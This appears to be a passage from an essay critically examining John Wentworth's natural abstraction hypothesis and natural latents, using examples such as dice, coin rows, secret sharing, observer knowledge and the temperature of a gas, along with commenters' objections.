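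Wentworth's own picture of abstraction fits this reply. In his example of a turning gear, reported by Erik and colleagues, someone can work out how fast the gear turns from any small patch of it, but not the exact velocity of an atom far from that patch. He expects most information to be like the atom's velocity, because interactions are local and noise destroys most of what passes through a long series of them. Only a small amount of information would then have many copies, and different learners would tend to find that same information.

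Having many copies of a variable ensures redundancy but not mediation. Suppose 100 cells in a row each hold a copy of a bit s, and each of the 99 pairs of neighbours also shares a private bit. A random halving separates each pair with probability one half, so the two sides still share 49.5 bits on average given s. A single cut down the middle separates only one pair, so the sides share 1 bit given s. A random halving is therefore very likely to leave copies of s on both sides, but it also leaves the sides much less independent given s than the single cut does.

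Every halving of these cells still has an exact natural latent, but it consists of s together with the private bits of the separated pairs, so it changes from one halving to the next. If neighbours tend to have similar values but don't share an exact copy of anything, there may be no exact natural latent. With the 50th cell left out, cells 1 to 49 and cells 51 to 100 have only s in common, so s is the natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's examples use separated variables for this reason, such as regions of gas that are not too close together.

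Copies also don't protect against recodings that mix variables. Suppose a learner keeps the bit s from the first cell and then records, for each later cell, only whether its copy of s differs from the one before. The 100 copies of s become one copy and 99 zeros. However the recoded variables are then split in half, even at random, only one half contains s. The recoding doesn't look especially contrived, since each new entry depends on just two adjacent cells, and video compression similarly saves space by storing changes between frames.

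### Space and time as a privileged split

Wentworth replied to the review that the local structure of the physical world strongly favours one way of dividing it up. He saw no point in variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and an agent's senses wouldn't normally mix them either. A learner can still choose how to describe each patch, but that choice doesn't change the latent.

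One reviewer doubted that all reasonable descriptions are local in this sense. For example, it seems reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it, but the centre of mass depends on every particle. The reviewer also pointed out that a series of local recodings, each overlapping the last, can combine into one that involves distant variables.

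Recording differences between neighbouring cells illustrates this second worry. A learner can do this in 99 steps, starting from the far end and changing one cell at a time using the cell next to it. The result is local in only one direction, because two adjacent cells determine each new entry, but recovering the last cell's original value requires all 100 new entries.

Wentworth's reply succeeds if the recoding is local in both directions. Suppose that each new variable depends only on old cells at most r places away, and each old cell depends only on new variables at most r places away. If we leave a gap of r places on each side of the cut, the new variables to the left of the gap depend only on old cells to the left of the cut, and likewise on the right, so the mediation error can't rise. The new variables on each side also determine all the old cells on that side more than 2r places from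 the cut, so a latent that can be read from those cells can still be read after the recoding. Such recodings therefore do no harm to information copied throughout two regions much wider than r.

Even with this restriction, space doesn't determine where to draw the boundaries between observables. Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle on the left and a dog on the right, and their colours are unrelated. If the observables are the top and bottom halves, each half shows part of the bicycle and part of the dog, so the natural latent contains both colours. If the observables are the left and right halves, which are just as local, the natural latent contains neither. To get the bicycle's colour alone, a learner has to take patches from the bicycle, as Wentworth and Lorell do in their example, so it must already know which parts of the picture show the bicycle.

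A learner could instead try many pairs of patches and keep whichever latents recur. Eisenstat's theory of condensation does something like this by allowing a latent for every subset of the observables. That avoids committing to one grouping, but it still requires a list of variables to take subsets of, and the librarian's XOR entries would change that list.

### Information that parts hold only jointly

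Some information is in the whole but not in any single part. Bob's two hidden coins were an example, since only the pair reveals the die. If the coins themselves are the observables, whether they match has a redundancy error of 1 bit, the maximum. It isn't a mediator either, because anyone who knows whether the coins match can work out each coin from the other.

Information of this kind is called synergistic. Erik and colleagues discuss partial information decomposition, a method that divides the information two variables carry about a third into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Researchers proposed several properties that a measure of redundancy should have, then found that no measure could have all of them, and many rival definitions followed. Wentworth told the reviewers that he doesn't find the method useful for his purposes, because it deals with small systems and he expects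 a well-behaved definition only for large ones.

The problem also arises for large systems, as a reader argued in a forum discussion. Almost any atom in a dog could just as well be part of a cat or an elephant, so being a dog isn't redundant over atoms. Larger chunks may help, particularly if they contain DNA. But in a precisely built nanomachine, the position of one arm might be consistent with either gathering material or travelling, and it may be impossible to tell from any small chunk which the machine is doing.

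The reader considered using moments in a video as the observables instead of regions of space. Each frame is enough to recognise the dog, so the latent is redundant over time even though it isn't redundant over atoms. Whether "dog" is natural would then depend on which split a learner used. The reader thought this solution unambitious because many abstractions seem to be about what the parts do together at one time.

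Wentworth agreed that the problem was open. He wanted a condition weaker than requiring the dog to be recognisable from each atom alone, but stronger than requiring only that it remain recognisable when one atom is missing. Perhaps most random samples of 2 per cent of the atoms should be enough to recognise it. But information can be hidden so that it can be recovered from any 2 per cent of the variables, while nothing can be learned about it from fewer. He believed that this would require variables with enormous entropy, in which case a limit on their size might exclude such cases.

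But secret sharing, a standard technique in cryptography, achieves it with small variables. One scheme uses a random polynomial of degree 19 over a finite field with 1,024 elements, which is a system of 1,024 numbers that can be added, multiplied and divided. Each of 1,000 parts holds the polynomial's value at a different point, which takes only 10 bits, and the secret is the value at one further point. Any 20 parts determine the whole polynomial and therefore the secret, but any 19 leave every possible secret equally likely.

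The natural latent then depends on the size of the groups. If each observable has 10 parts, the two are independent and the natural latent is a constant. If each has 20 parts, each one determines the polynomial, and the natural latent has 200 bits. Dogs are presumably unlike this example, but limiting the size of the variables isn't enough to rule such cases out.

The reader tentatively proposed building abstractions in levels. Molecules would be latents over atoms, and the latents at each level would be the observables for the next. This would give a learner a reason to group atoms one way rather than another, but the learner would still have to start with some lowest-level variables.

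### Where the variables come from

Another commenter raised the circularity problem that the bicycle photograph illustrates. If "dog" names a cluster of animals with similar fur, genomes and barks, a learner must already know to compare those properties, so the problem of choosing objects becomes one of choosing properties, or axes.

Wentworth distinguished the circularity from the choice of axes, and thought the circularity was harmless because ordinary clustering programs have it too. Such a program starts with a guessed grouping of animals, calculates the typical properties of each group, moves each animal to the group it fits best, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. Membership and typical properties depend on each other, but through two different equations, which together usually have only a few solutions.

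He relied on robustness for the choice of axes. A learner who compares genomes and a learner who compares faces, fur and barks will both find a cluster of dogs. This is a version of the argument from many copies, applied to properties instead of places. It is convincing for learners who select from a list of ordinary properties, but less so if the properties themselves are in question. If every property on the list mixes two ordinary ones, as "grue" does, learners may find different clusters or none.

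Erik and colleagues found that every definition of a natural abstraction Wentworth had proposed by 2023 depended on the choice of variables. One of his early results, the telephone theorem, concerned which information survives passing through a long chain of variables, and its abstractions also depended on where one drew the boundaries between near and far. His later definitions did not need these boundaries, but they still needed a probability distribution over a chosen set of variables. Erik and colleagues conceded that many practical situations might have one intuitively right set, though they called this "extremely speculative" and knew of no good theory for finding it.

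The 2025 theorem doesn't supply one either, because it takes the split as given. Physical locality gives different learners a reason to reach similar splits, especially for information that is copied across large regions. Learners might also agree because their senses happen to be alike, and that agreement would be weaker evidence about the world.

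## Sensors, background knowledge and goals

The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. Even if they sit at the same table and divide what they see in the same way, their probabilities may differ because one of them knows more or has better eyesight. It is less clear whether their goals can also affect their probabilities.

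### What an observer already knows

Mediation and redundancy are conditions on the probabilities in somebody's model. In the example of Carol's coin, Wentworth and Lorell say that the flips are independent given the bias "under her model". A reader asked whether the agents only had to believe this, even if the flips weren't independent in some further sense, and Wentworth confirmed that believing it was enough.

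For example, somebody draws a die from the original box, which holds one die that usually lands on six and one that rarely does, and rolls it in two batches of five in front of three observers. Alice knows only how the draw works, a friend has heard a rumour that makes her 99 per cent sure it is the first die, and a witness saw which die was drawn.

| Observer | Uncertainty about the die | Natural latents, with a tolerance of 0.1 bits |
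|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 bit | Which die it is |
| The friend | 0.08 bits | Which die it is, or a constant |
| The witness | 0 bits | A constant |

For Alice, the two batches share about 0.92 bits, so a constant is a very poor mediator. For the witness, they share no information, so there is nothing to explain. The friend is in between, and for her the batches share at most 0.08 bits, which is within the tolerance even if she ignores the die.

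All three are watching the same rolls, so the difference comes entirely from what they know. Alice's latent won't last, because after fifty rolls she will be practically certain which die it is, and further batches will be independent for her too.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because "which die it is" still satisfies both conditions for the witness, though it has become a constant because she knows its value. Wentworth drew a similar distinction between working out that a variable exists and knowing its value. His example was the genome of a species of tree. People could infer that something carried the information that made the trees alike long before anyone could read the sequence. On this view, the three observers have the same concept and differ only in how much they know about its value. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* makes the related general point that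 if a latent stays natural over a mixture of distributions when the weights change, it is also natural over each distribution in the mixture.

The premise of equal probabilities is therefore stronger than this case requires. Alice and her friend would bet differently on the rolls, but both can identify the die by checking whether most of the rolls are sixes. This rule fails less than once in a hundred batches whichever die it is, so their odds on the die hardly matter.

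However, this defence requires the witness to consider possibilities she knows to be false, and someone has to choose which ones. If she imagines only that the other die in the box could have been drawn, the latent is which die was drawn, but if she also imagines that the person rolling might cheat, the latent may have to include whether they did.

### An observer who knows everything

The extreme case is an observer who knows the *microstate* of a gas, meaning the exact position and velocity of every molecule. Every variable that is determined by the microstate has zero entropy for this observer, so the only natural latent is a constant. The gas still has a temperature, but learning it would give the observer no new information. Wentworth and Lorell begin their account of the gas with someone who is unsure of the temperature. The claim that temperature is a natural latent is therefore about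 both the gas and an observer who doesn't know its microstate.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Daniel Filan asked why anything in the world would be uncertain if physics is deterministic. Wentworth answered that many states of a system produce the same observations, because rulers and eyes have limited precision. An observer is also part of the world and has far too few atoms to record the states of all the others. Chaos adds to the uncertainty by magnifying small gaps in what anyone knows.

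Wentworth added that an observer's ignorance is measurable. Filan could guess where some billiard balls are, someone else could measure their positions to the nanometre, and a comparison would show how many bits of information Filan had. The probabilities in the definition therefore aren't a matter of taste, even though they belong to an observer. Nobody will ever know the whole microstate of a gas, so the extreme case doesn't undermine temperature in practice. But physical limits guarantee only that every observer is ignorant of a great deal, and different observers may be ignorant of different things.

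### Pressure and the position of one particle

In a conversation with Wentworth about these differences, Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction because people care about large-scale patterns, and that it wouldn't be useful to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle.

Wentworth replied that pressure would be natural even then. Suppose this person wants to predict the particle's position from earlier data on the gas. Pressure, volume and temperature summarise everything in the earlier state that bears on the later state, including the particle's position, provided that the two states are not too close in time. He allowed an exception for someone who cares only about a fine detail of the position, such as its tenth binary digit, because no data will improve on a blind guess and there is nothing to summarise.

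Soto was not persuaded, arguing that each value of the pressure groups together a vast number of microstates, and that one could group them by the particle's location instead. Knowing the pressure doesn't help anyone find the particle, so someone who cares only about its location has no reason to track the pressure.

Soto is right about this if a natural abstraction has to satisfy both conditions. Suppose the pressure is equally likely to be high or low, and X₁ and X₂ are the whole gas at an earlier and a later time. The pressure can then be a natural latent of 1 bit. If X₂ is instead only which half of the container the particle is in, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The pressure is still a mediator, but it fails redundancy because X₂ leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about it. The only natural latent is then a constant. Wentworth's argument shows that pressure is a sufficient summary, which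 is the mediation condition, but doesn't cover redundancy.

Wentworth next replied that people don't get to choose which groupings to track. Their observations determine which states they can tell apart, and their only choice is whether to throw away more information. Someone with ordinary instruments can't follow a single particle for long, whatever they care about.

Soto accepted this and turned it into a general claim. Let S be all the distinctions that an observer's senses can make. Natural abstractions summarise S, so an observer with different senses has a different S and possibly different abstractions. The abstractions might also depend on goals if they were defined as summaries for a particular variable instead of for the whole of S. Soto asked whether Wentworth disagreed, and Wentworth said that it all sounded right.

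Wentworth accepts that natural latents are relative to an observer's sensors. This follows from the definition, because sensors determine the observables. A grey-scale camera, for example, can't tell a red bicycle from a green one.

### Building better instruments

Soto then asked why this didn't worry Wentworth, who hopes to find human concepts inside AI systems and use them to redirect the systems' goals. A system might acquire a goal involving some pattern of molecules and develop concepts that nobody else understands.

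Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. He compared them to a board game in which the players find out only late in the game what counts as winning. Until then, they do best by gathering information, resources and tools that would be useful for almost any objective. Such players learn many natural abstractions in advance and can pick up others when they need them. He claimed that humans are like this and that any AI system capable enough to be dangerous would be too. If such a system cared about a pattern of molecules, people could learn the concept by paying attention to that pattern.

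Soto described how building instruments might overcome differences in sensors. People can't see infrared light, but they can build thermal cameras. As observers build more instruments, they can make more distinctions, and observers who start with very different senses may eventually be able to make nearly the same ones.

With a red filter, the grey-scale camera can distinguish a red bicycle from a green one, because the red one stays bright and the green one goes dark. Colour is then a natural latent over pairs of pictures, one taken with the filter and one without. But adding the filter changes the observables, and the theorem still doesn't apply to agents with different observables. The reply that agents can build instruments is a separate prediction that capable agents will end up with the same observables.

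This prediction depends on assumptions about the world and the agents. A hidden variable must affect something an observer can already sense, as colour affects the brightness seen through a filter. Soto made this explicit by assuming that a simple set of laws connects everything observable. The agents must also have the means to build instruments, and goals varied enough to make building them worthwhile. A learner with one fixed task may never need a second sensor. The order in which agents discover things must also not matter much in the long run. Soto found this last assumption reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it, which the conversation doesn't contain.

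The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that such assumptions leave little of the hypothesis. If two systems need similar senses, environments, constraints and goals before they share concepts, the hypothesis is close to the claim that identical systems think alike. In a reply to the essay, Wentworth accepted only the requirement of a similar environment. He said that senses can differ, but that the more they differ, the more capable the systems have to be before they converge. He also expects capable, general systems with different goals to converge, and said that it would count against the hypothesis if they didn't. Weaker systems may use only some of the natural abstractions, but he expects them all to draw from the same discrete set.

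Another reader of the essay cited deaf-blind people who follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face as evidence that people can reach the same concepts through very different senses. The example is good evidence that touch can replace hearing, but it doesn't show that deaf-blind people would have formed the concepts without help, because the speakers already had them.

A commenter on Soto's conversation raised a harder problem, which is that understanding somebody else's concept is different from finding a pattern in one's own data. The concept may rest on a series of simpler concepts that one also lacks. The commenter thought gas was a misleading example because it has only one obvious set of summary variables, whereas most situations have many. Two agents equally able to learn them may each learn a different few.

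### How far the world constrains concepts

Other commenters thought that Soto gave too much weight to the observer. One complained that people notice how concepts depend on the senses and conclude that any concept will do. The commenter cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of the centre point of America, with half the population on either side. Anyone can define this point, but it explains very little. The commenter suspected that nearly any mind that tried to model the world would, however, arrive at the concept of pressure.

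The centre point can fail either condition, depending on the observables. If they are regions of the country, nobody can find the national centre from the population of one region, so it isn't redundant. If they are two large random samples of the population, each sample gives roughly the right point, but the point isn't a mediator. Even given the centre, the samples would share other information, such as how many people live in Texas.

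Soto agreed that the world shapes concepts, but replied that it might shape different observers' concepts differently. He also argued that it is circular to call a variable natural because it helps to control many other things, since one must first say which other things matter. Counting them wouldn't work, because for any variable, however useless it seems, one can construct just as many groupings of microstates that it affects. This is true if every grouping counts equally, but most of these groupings would be practically impossible for any physical observer to detect, which is a reason to give them less weight. The commenter's position therefore holds in a weaker form, as a claim about the observers that physics allows.

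### Two claims about goals

One might claim that an agent's goals change which natural latents exist, or only which ones the agent tracks.

If the observables and their probabilities stay the same, the claim that goals change which latents exist is false, because neither condition mentions goals.

*Abstractions are not Natural* proposes a game as a counterexample. The board is a six-by-six grid of pixels, each black or white at random, and a player can move around it and flip pixels. One player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Another scores a point for each white pixel on the rim and each black pixel in the central four-by-four square. According to the essay, if both have to use short programs, the first would likely form concepts of top and bottom, and the second concepts of rim and centre.

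This is plausible, but none of these concepts is a natural latent over the starting board. If the pixels are independent, so are any two parts of the board, and only a constant qualifies. The game therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it is evidence against the broader idea that the concepts minds find useful are always natural latents.

Agents can create natural latents by changing the world to suit their goals. Suppose someone finds a finished board and thinks the two players are equally likely to have produced it. Assuming perfect play, the first player leaves both top corners black and the second leaves both white, so the observer can tell who played from either the left half or the right half. Knowing who played also determines the whole board. The player's identity, and with it the scoring rule, is therefore an exact natural latent of 1 bit.

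Goals can also affect which observables a learner uses. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that it is more useful to think of a whale as a fish when studying body shapes, but as a mammal when studying metabolism or genomes. Both groupings are sound, and researchers choose which data to compare according to their purpose. Similarly, the person who cared about only one particle reduced X₂ from the whole gas to that particle's position.

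Goals clearly change what an agent tracks. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find flowers, but most people never learn to read the dance. Wentworth agrees that nobody can track every natural abstraction, since the world contains too many objects.

Selective attention limits what the theorem guarantees. If Bob takes no interest in bicycles, his model may contain nothing that makes patches of a bicycle independent of one another. His latent then doesn't mediate between those patches, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it determines the colour. He could learn the concept if he had a reason to, but that claim comes from the earlier prediction about general intelligence, not from the theorem.

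### Probabilities that almost match

The proof requires Alice's latent to have small redundancy errors under Bob's probabilities. Alice can check this from her own errors if their probabilities are identical, but otherwise she would have to know his.

For an exact natural latent, Alice needs to know very little. She and Bob only have to agree on which combinations of outcomes are impossible. Suppose the low die lands on 1 or 2 and the high die lands on 3 or 4. Bob may believe that the low die comes out nine times in ten, and he may be wrong about how it is loaded. As long as he also rules out mixed pairs, such as a 1 followed by a 3, he can identify the die from either roll. Any perfect mediator in his model therefore determines Alice's latent.

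Approximate latents are much more fragile, as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows with a communication line. X₁ is a message of a million random bits, and X₂ is the line's output. Alice thinks the line copies the message perfectly, with a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that it produces random noise instead. Bob thinks the line produces random noise, with a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that it copies the message perfectly instead.

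The post measures the gap between the two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of bits of evidence that data from one distribution provide against the other. The divergence is about 50 bits in each direction. The message is a natural latent for Alice, and a constant is one for Bob, each with errors of about a billionth of a bit. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. With longer messages and smaller probabilities, this mismatch can be made arbitrarily large relative to the divergence.

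Although fifty bits is small beside a million, Alice and Bob are far from agreeing, because she is almost certain that the output will match the message and he is almost certain that it won't. The post suggests that a different measure might be better. One candidate is the largest factor, c, by which their probabilities for any event differ. If Alice gives her rule for reading the latent a probability δ of failing, Bob gives it a probability of at most cδ. When c is 2, the rule is nearly as good for him as for her. For the communication line, c is about 2⁵⁰, which is large enough that he can be almost certain of a failure she considers almost impossible.

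A learner can cross this gap on its own by observing something it had assigned a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. One reader of the post didn't see this as a defect, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment should be able to change how a neuroscientist divides up the brain.

Another suggestion in the comments was that a realistic agent would keep separate latents for the two hypotheses, along with a probability for each. This works well for the communication line, where the latent is whether the line works and, if it does, what the message is. This latent is a perfect mediator for both Alice and Bob, and its redundancy errors are far below a billionth of a bit. It has nearly a million bits of entropy for her and almost none for him, so, like Alice and the witness at the dice table, they have the same variable but different knowledge of its value. But this requires both of them to have thought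 of both hypotheses.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers other repairs. One builds each agent's latent by a standard recipe, redrawing every observable at random given the others. In the example, the two latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. The post proves a general bound for this recipe but calls the bound mediocre because it worsens as the number of observables grows. Another repair defines natural latents by a single true distribution that both agents try to approximate. This would remove the learner from the definition, but it raises Filan's question again, because in a deterministic world the true probability of the actual microstate is 1.

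Wentworth has pointed to a version of the theory that avoids the problem. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs that generate the data. It proves that when suitable versions of the two conditions hold, a short program can compute one agent's latent from the other's. Differences between the agents' initial assumptions only add to the error. A reader objected that both agents must have the same data points, so they now have to agree on their data instead of their probabilities.

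### Data that only partly overlap

The theorem requires the agents to agree only about X₁ and X₂, which Wentworth and Lorell say can be a small part of what the agents observe. One commenter thought this left out the more interesting problem. If Alice has spreadsheets A and C, and Bob has B and C, how could she tell him about a pattern that occurs only in A, when his model has no variable for it? Wentworth agreed that the theory is oversimplified in this respect.

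Learners with different sensors can share some latents but not others. If red and green paint look equally bright, the colour camera and the grey-scale camera can support the same probabilities for the brightness of every patch. Suppose dusk darkens all the patches, and nothing else connects their brightness. Whether it was dusk is then a natural latent over data that both cameras record, so it can be translated between models built from either camera. The bicycle's colour can't be translated between those models unless someone fits a filter to the grey-scale camera.

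## Energy and temperature in a gas as a test case

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis rely on the gas more than on any other example, and it is their best one. Nobody could follow all the molecules in a box of gas, but an engineer can learn nearly everything useful about the gas from a few numbers. If the physics of the gas determines which numbers these are, observers with different senses, knowledge and goals should still arrive at them.

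### How collisions destroy predictions

In a box of argon at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, an atom travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, roughly 200 times its own diameter. Because atoms are round, a small sideways error in where one atom strikes another produces an error in the direction in which it leaves, and the resulting error in position grows until the next collision. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by a hundred or more. In a purely classical picture, someone who knows an atom's path to 20 decimal places can't predict where it will be after ten collisions, which take less than two billionths of a second. Ten more decimal places would extend the prediction by only five collisions.

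In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth compares this to a function with a million input bits whose output for each possible input was set by a coin toss. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 input bits has, on average, less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output. Almost all functions behave like this, so a quantity that stays predictable when some details are missing is exceptional.

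Collisions pass energy from one atom to another without changing the total, so they don't amplify an error in the total. The number of atoms and the volume of the box also stay fixed. Once other information about the gas has become useless, the best forecast of the atoms' speeds is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution for that energy, number of atoms and volume.

### Why every sizeable region shows the temperature

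Collisions also spread energy evenly through the gas. The temperature of argon is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its atoms, so it can be estimated from the atoms in any region. For a region of N atoms, the typical relative error is √(2/(3N)).

| Width of a cubic region | Number of atoms | Typical error at 300 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nanometres | 25 | 50 degrees |
| 1 micrometre | 25 million | 0.05 degrees |
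| 1 millimetre | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0000015 degrees |

Two regions a micrometre wide therefore give nearly the same temperature, as the redundancy condition requires. For mediation, Wentworth and Lorell expect chaos to make regions nearly independent given the temperature, provided they are not too close together. Atoms on either side of a shared boundary push on each other, so their positions are not quite independent.

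No region determines the temperature exactly, so under strict redundancy the latent has to be a rounded temperature. Two regions still share information about the digits that rounding drops.

### Information that survives a long chain

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* treats the gas as one case of a general result, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The original message is M₀, and each later version, M₁, M₂ and so on, depends only on the one before.

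1. The information that a message carries about M₀ can't increase from one step to the next, because no player has another source.
2. It can't fall below zero, so it approaches some limit.
3. Near the limit, each step loses almost nothing.
4. A step that loses nothing has a special form. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* shows that M₁ and M₂ carry equal information about M₀ exactly when every pair of values that can occur together gives the same odds on M₀. Those odds are then a function of M₁ and also a function of M₂.

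Like redundancy, step 4 yields a function of each message that always has the same value. In the gas, the messages are snapshots of all the atoms at successive moments, and the energy, the number of atoms and the volume are always the same from one snapshot to the next.

Individual copies need not be exact if there are many of them. Wentworth imagines someone who, in each round, cuts two new pieces of string to match each old one, with a small independent error in each cut, and throws the old ones away. Each line of copies drifts further from the original length. But the number of pieces doubles every round, so the typical error in their average never exceeds that of a single cut.

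One commenter found the mathematics close to tautological, since it amounts to the claim that information loss cannot continue forever. The commenter also did not know how to find the conserved quantities of a general system. Both points are fair. Another limitation is that the theorem describes an infinitely long chain.

Wentworth and Lorell offer a finite counterpart for a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. If, over some waiting time, one part of the state almost certainly keeps its value while the rest becomes nearly independent of where it started, then the first part is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states.

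For example, suppose the state is two fair bits, one fast and one slow. At each step, the fast bit flips with probability 1 in 100 and the slow bit with probability 1 in a million. In the next table, the latent is the initial value of the slow bit.

| Steps between the two states | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 300 | 0.000004 bits | 0.004 bits |
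| 1,000,000 | 0 bits | 0.99 bits |

After 10 steps, the later state still contains evidence about the initial fast bit, so the slow bit doesn't mediate. After a million steps, it contains almost no evidence about the initial slow bit. The slow bit is a good natural latent only for waiting times in between.

A real gas has a similar window. If someone heats one side of a box of argon ten centimetres wide, the temperature takes about a minute to even out if nothing stirs the gas. Over a longer time, heat leaks through the walls and the energy changes too. Another commenter suggested describing every quantity by its rate of decay, with perfectly conserved quantities at one end of the scale.

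### The territory-first claim

In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth argues that after a short time, a gas's energy, particle count and volume summarise everything that anyone can use to predict its motion, whether the observer is "a human or a superintelligence or an alien". He calls this approach "territory-first" because it explains an abstraction by the properties of a physical system, with little reference to minds.

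The argument requires regions of a certain size, a suitable waiting time, measurements of finite precision, and equilibrium. Any observer would get a poor estimate of the temperature from a region of 25 atoms, and a gas that hasn't reached equilibrium has no single temperature.

Some observers have better instruments than others, but none could measure a gas precisely enough to predict each atom's path one second ahead. A classical forecast that far ahead would require more than ten billion decimal places for every atom, and quantum mechanics rules out far less ambitious forecasts. Measuring an atom's position more precisely makes its momentum less certain. After a flight of 70 nanometres, its sideways position is uncertain by at least about half a nanometre, more than its diameter, so even a superintelligence couldn't reliably predict which atom it will hit next.

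The argument also depends on atoms colliding with each other, which they don't do in the simplest textbook model of an ideal gas. Without these collisions, each atom would keep the same speed in a rectangular box with smooth, rigid walls. Each speed would then be a conserved quantity, and a complete summary would have to include them all.

Equilibrium is the most restrictive requirement. In a heated room, the air by the radiator is warmer than the air by the window, so a summary of the room needs more than one temperature. Wentworth's argument covers gases that reach equilibrium on their own. BSPS's *Time, and Time Again* calls the tendency to reach a unique equilibrium spontaneously the "minus first law", and distinguishes it from the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids certain falls in entropy. The territory-first claim depends on the minus first law.

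### Energy and parity

A commenter on *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* argued that a conserved quantity need not be a natural latent. Suppose the laws of physics turn over a random selection of coins in a long row of fair coins at each step, but always an even number. The parity of the row (whether the number of heads is odd or even) never changes. Over the individual coins, parity fails both conditions, as the match between Bob's two hidden coins did. It fails redundancy because all the coins but one give no evidence of the parity, and it fails mediation because anyone who knows the parity and all the other coins can work out the last one.

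Another commenter thought this would count against energy too, because anyone who knows the exact total energy and the energy of every region but one can find the last by subtraction. The first commenter replied that energy behaves like an average, so most of the variables are enough to estimate it well, and that the variables are independent once the energy and temperature are known.

If the observables are the two halves of an isolated box of gas, the exact total energy fails as a mediator, because anyone who knows it can subtract the energy of one half to get the energy of the other to unlimited precision. This subtraction works only if the observables cover the whole box. Given the exact total energy and number of atoms, two regions that each hold a quarter of the gas share about 0.17 bits, and two that each hold 1 per cent share about 0.00015 bits. Each region also gives a very accurate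 estimate of the energy per atom. In a row of fair coins, by contrast, leaving out one coin makes the others independent given the parity of the whole row, but it also removes all evidence of that parity, so only a constant is natural.

The second commenter also observed that after many steps, the row is equally likely to be any row with the original parity. Parity is therefore a natural latent if the observables are the whole row at two distant times, and it is an exact one in the limit. This shows that a conserved quantity can be a natural latent between two times without being one between two places. Energy is a natural latent in both cases because each sizeable region contains a fair sample of it.

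### Coarse-graining and two kinds of argon

Some critics deny that physics determines the macroscopic variables. To define the entropy of a gas, a physicist divides its possible microstates into cells and counts them, which is called *coarse-graining*. The motion of the atoms doesn't determine the size or shape of the cells. Without coarse-graining, entropy doesn't grow. McGlynn (2025) explains that, by Liouville's theorem, the density of possible states stays constant as an isolated gas evolves, so its Gibbs entropy can't change. The critics conclude that different observers could coarse-grain differently and arrive at different abstractions.

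This argument is stronger for entropy than for temperature. Halving the width of the cells along each of an atom's six coordinates of position and momentum adds 6 bits per atom to the entropy. Once the cells are small enough, halving them again adds practically nothing to the information that two regions share, because the extra digits in one region don't help predict the other region.

The critics also point out that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In argon it is proportional to average kinetic energy, but radiation has a temperature too, and its photons have no mass. The redundancy condition allows for this, because the functions f₁ and f₂ that recover the latent can be different. For example, someone can find the temperature of a hot oven from the air or from the glow of the walls.

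Entropy is a more troublesome example. In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), the physicist E. T. Jaynes treats total energy as a property of the microstate but denies that entropy is one. On his account, entropy measures how many microstates are compatible with the macroscopic variables an experimenter has chosen to measure or control. Two experimenters can therefore assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong.

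Jaynes imagines two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 dissolves in "Whifnium", an undiscovered element. If a present-day physicist removes a partition between them, nothing measurable happens, and the physicist correctly reports no change in entropy. A physicist of the next century has a Whifnium piston, which lets A2 through but blocks A1. With half a mole of each kind at 300 kelvin, A1 does about 860 joules of work as it expands and pushes the piston. A second piston, made of an element that lets only A1 through, yields the same amount of work from A2. To someone who doesn't know about the two kinds of argon, heat seems to have turned entirely into work, violating the second law.

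The physicist of the next century may also find a larger natural latent. Suppose a box contains an unknown proportion of A1. Whifnium makes it possible to measure that proportion in any sizeable region, so the latent includes it as well as the temperature. The proportion doesn't affect any observable without Whifnium.

The larger latent still determines the temperature, as the theorem implies. When one observer's instruments record everything that another's do in each region, and more, discarding the extra detail can't raise the mediation error. Any mediator between the detailed records therefore also mediates between the cruder ones and determines their natural latent. An alien with better instruments may have concepts that humans lack, but if it has a natural latent over its own records, it can recover the human latent from that one. The guarantee doesn't extend to an alien whose instruments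 miss something that human instruments record.

### Spin echoes

Liouville's theorem implies that the exact description of an isolated gas loses no information, so calling information "lost" can only mean that nobody is able to use it. Spin-echo experiments show that someone may later find a way to use it. An experimenter lines up the spins of a sample's atomic nuclei, which act as tiny magnets and rotate in a magnetic field. Because the field is slightly uneven, some spins rotate faster than others. They fan out, and their combined signal fades. A radio pulse then flips the spins so that the fastest are as far behind as they had been ahead. The faster spins catch up, and the signal returns.

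Suppose the experimenter records one bit by choosing between two opposite starting directions. If X₁ is the starting direction and X₂ is the total signal just after it has faded, X₁ and X₂ share no information and only a constant is a natural latent. If X₂ is instead the signal at the echo, the recorded bit is a natural latent. Someone without the radio transmitter needed to produce the echo would have judged the bit permanently lost.

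In *The Spin-Echo Experiments and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Ridderbos and Redhead (1998) argue that a coarse-grained description can't explain the echo because it ignores correlations that the dynamics create. After the signal fades, a sample that was once aligned looks the same as one that never was, but only the first will produce an echo.

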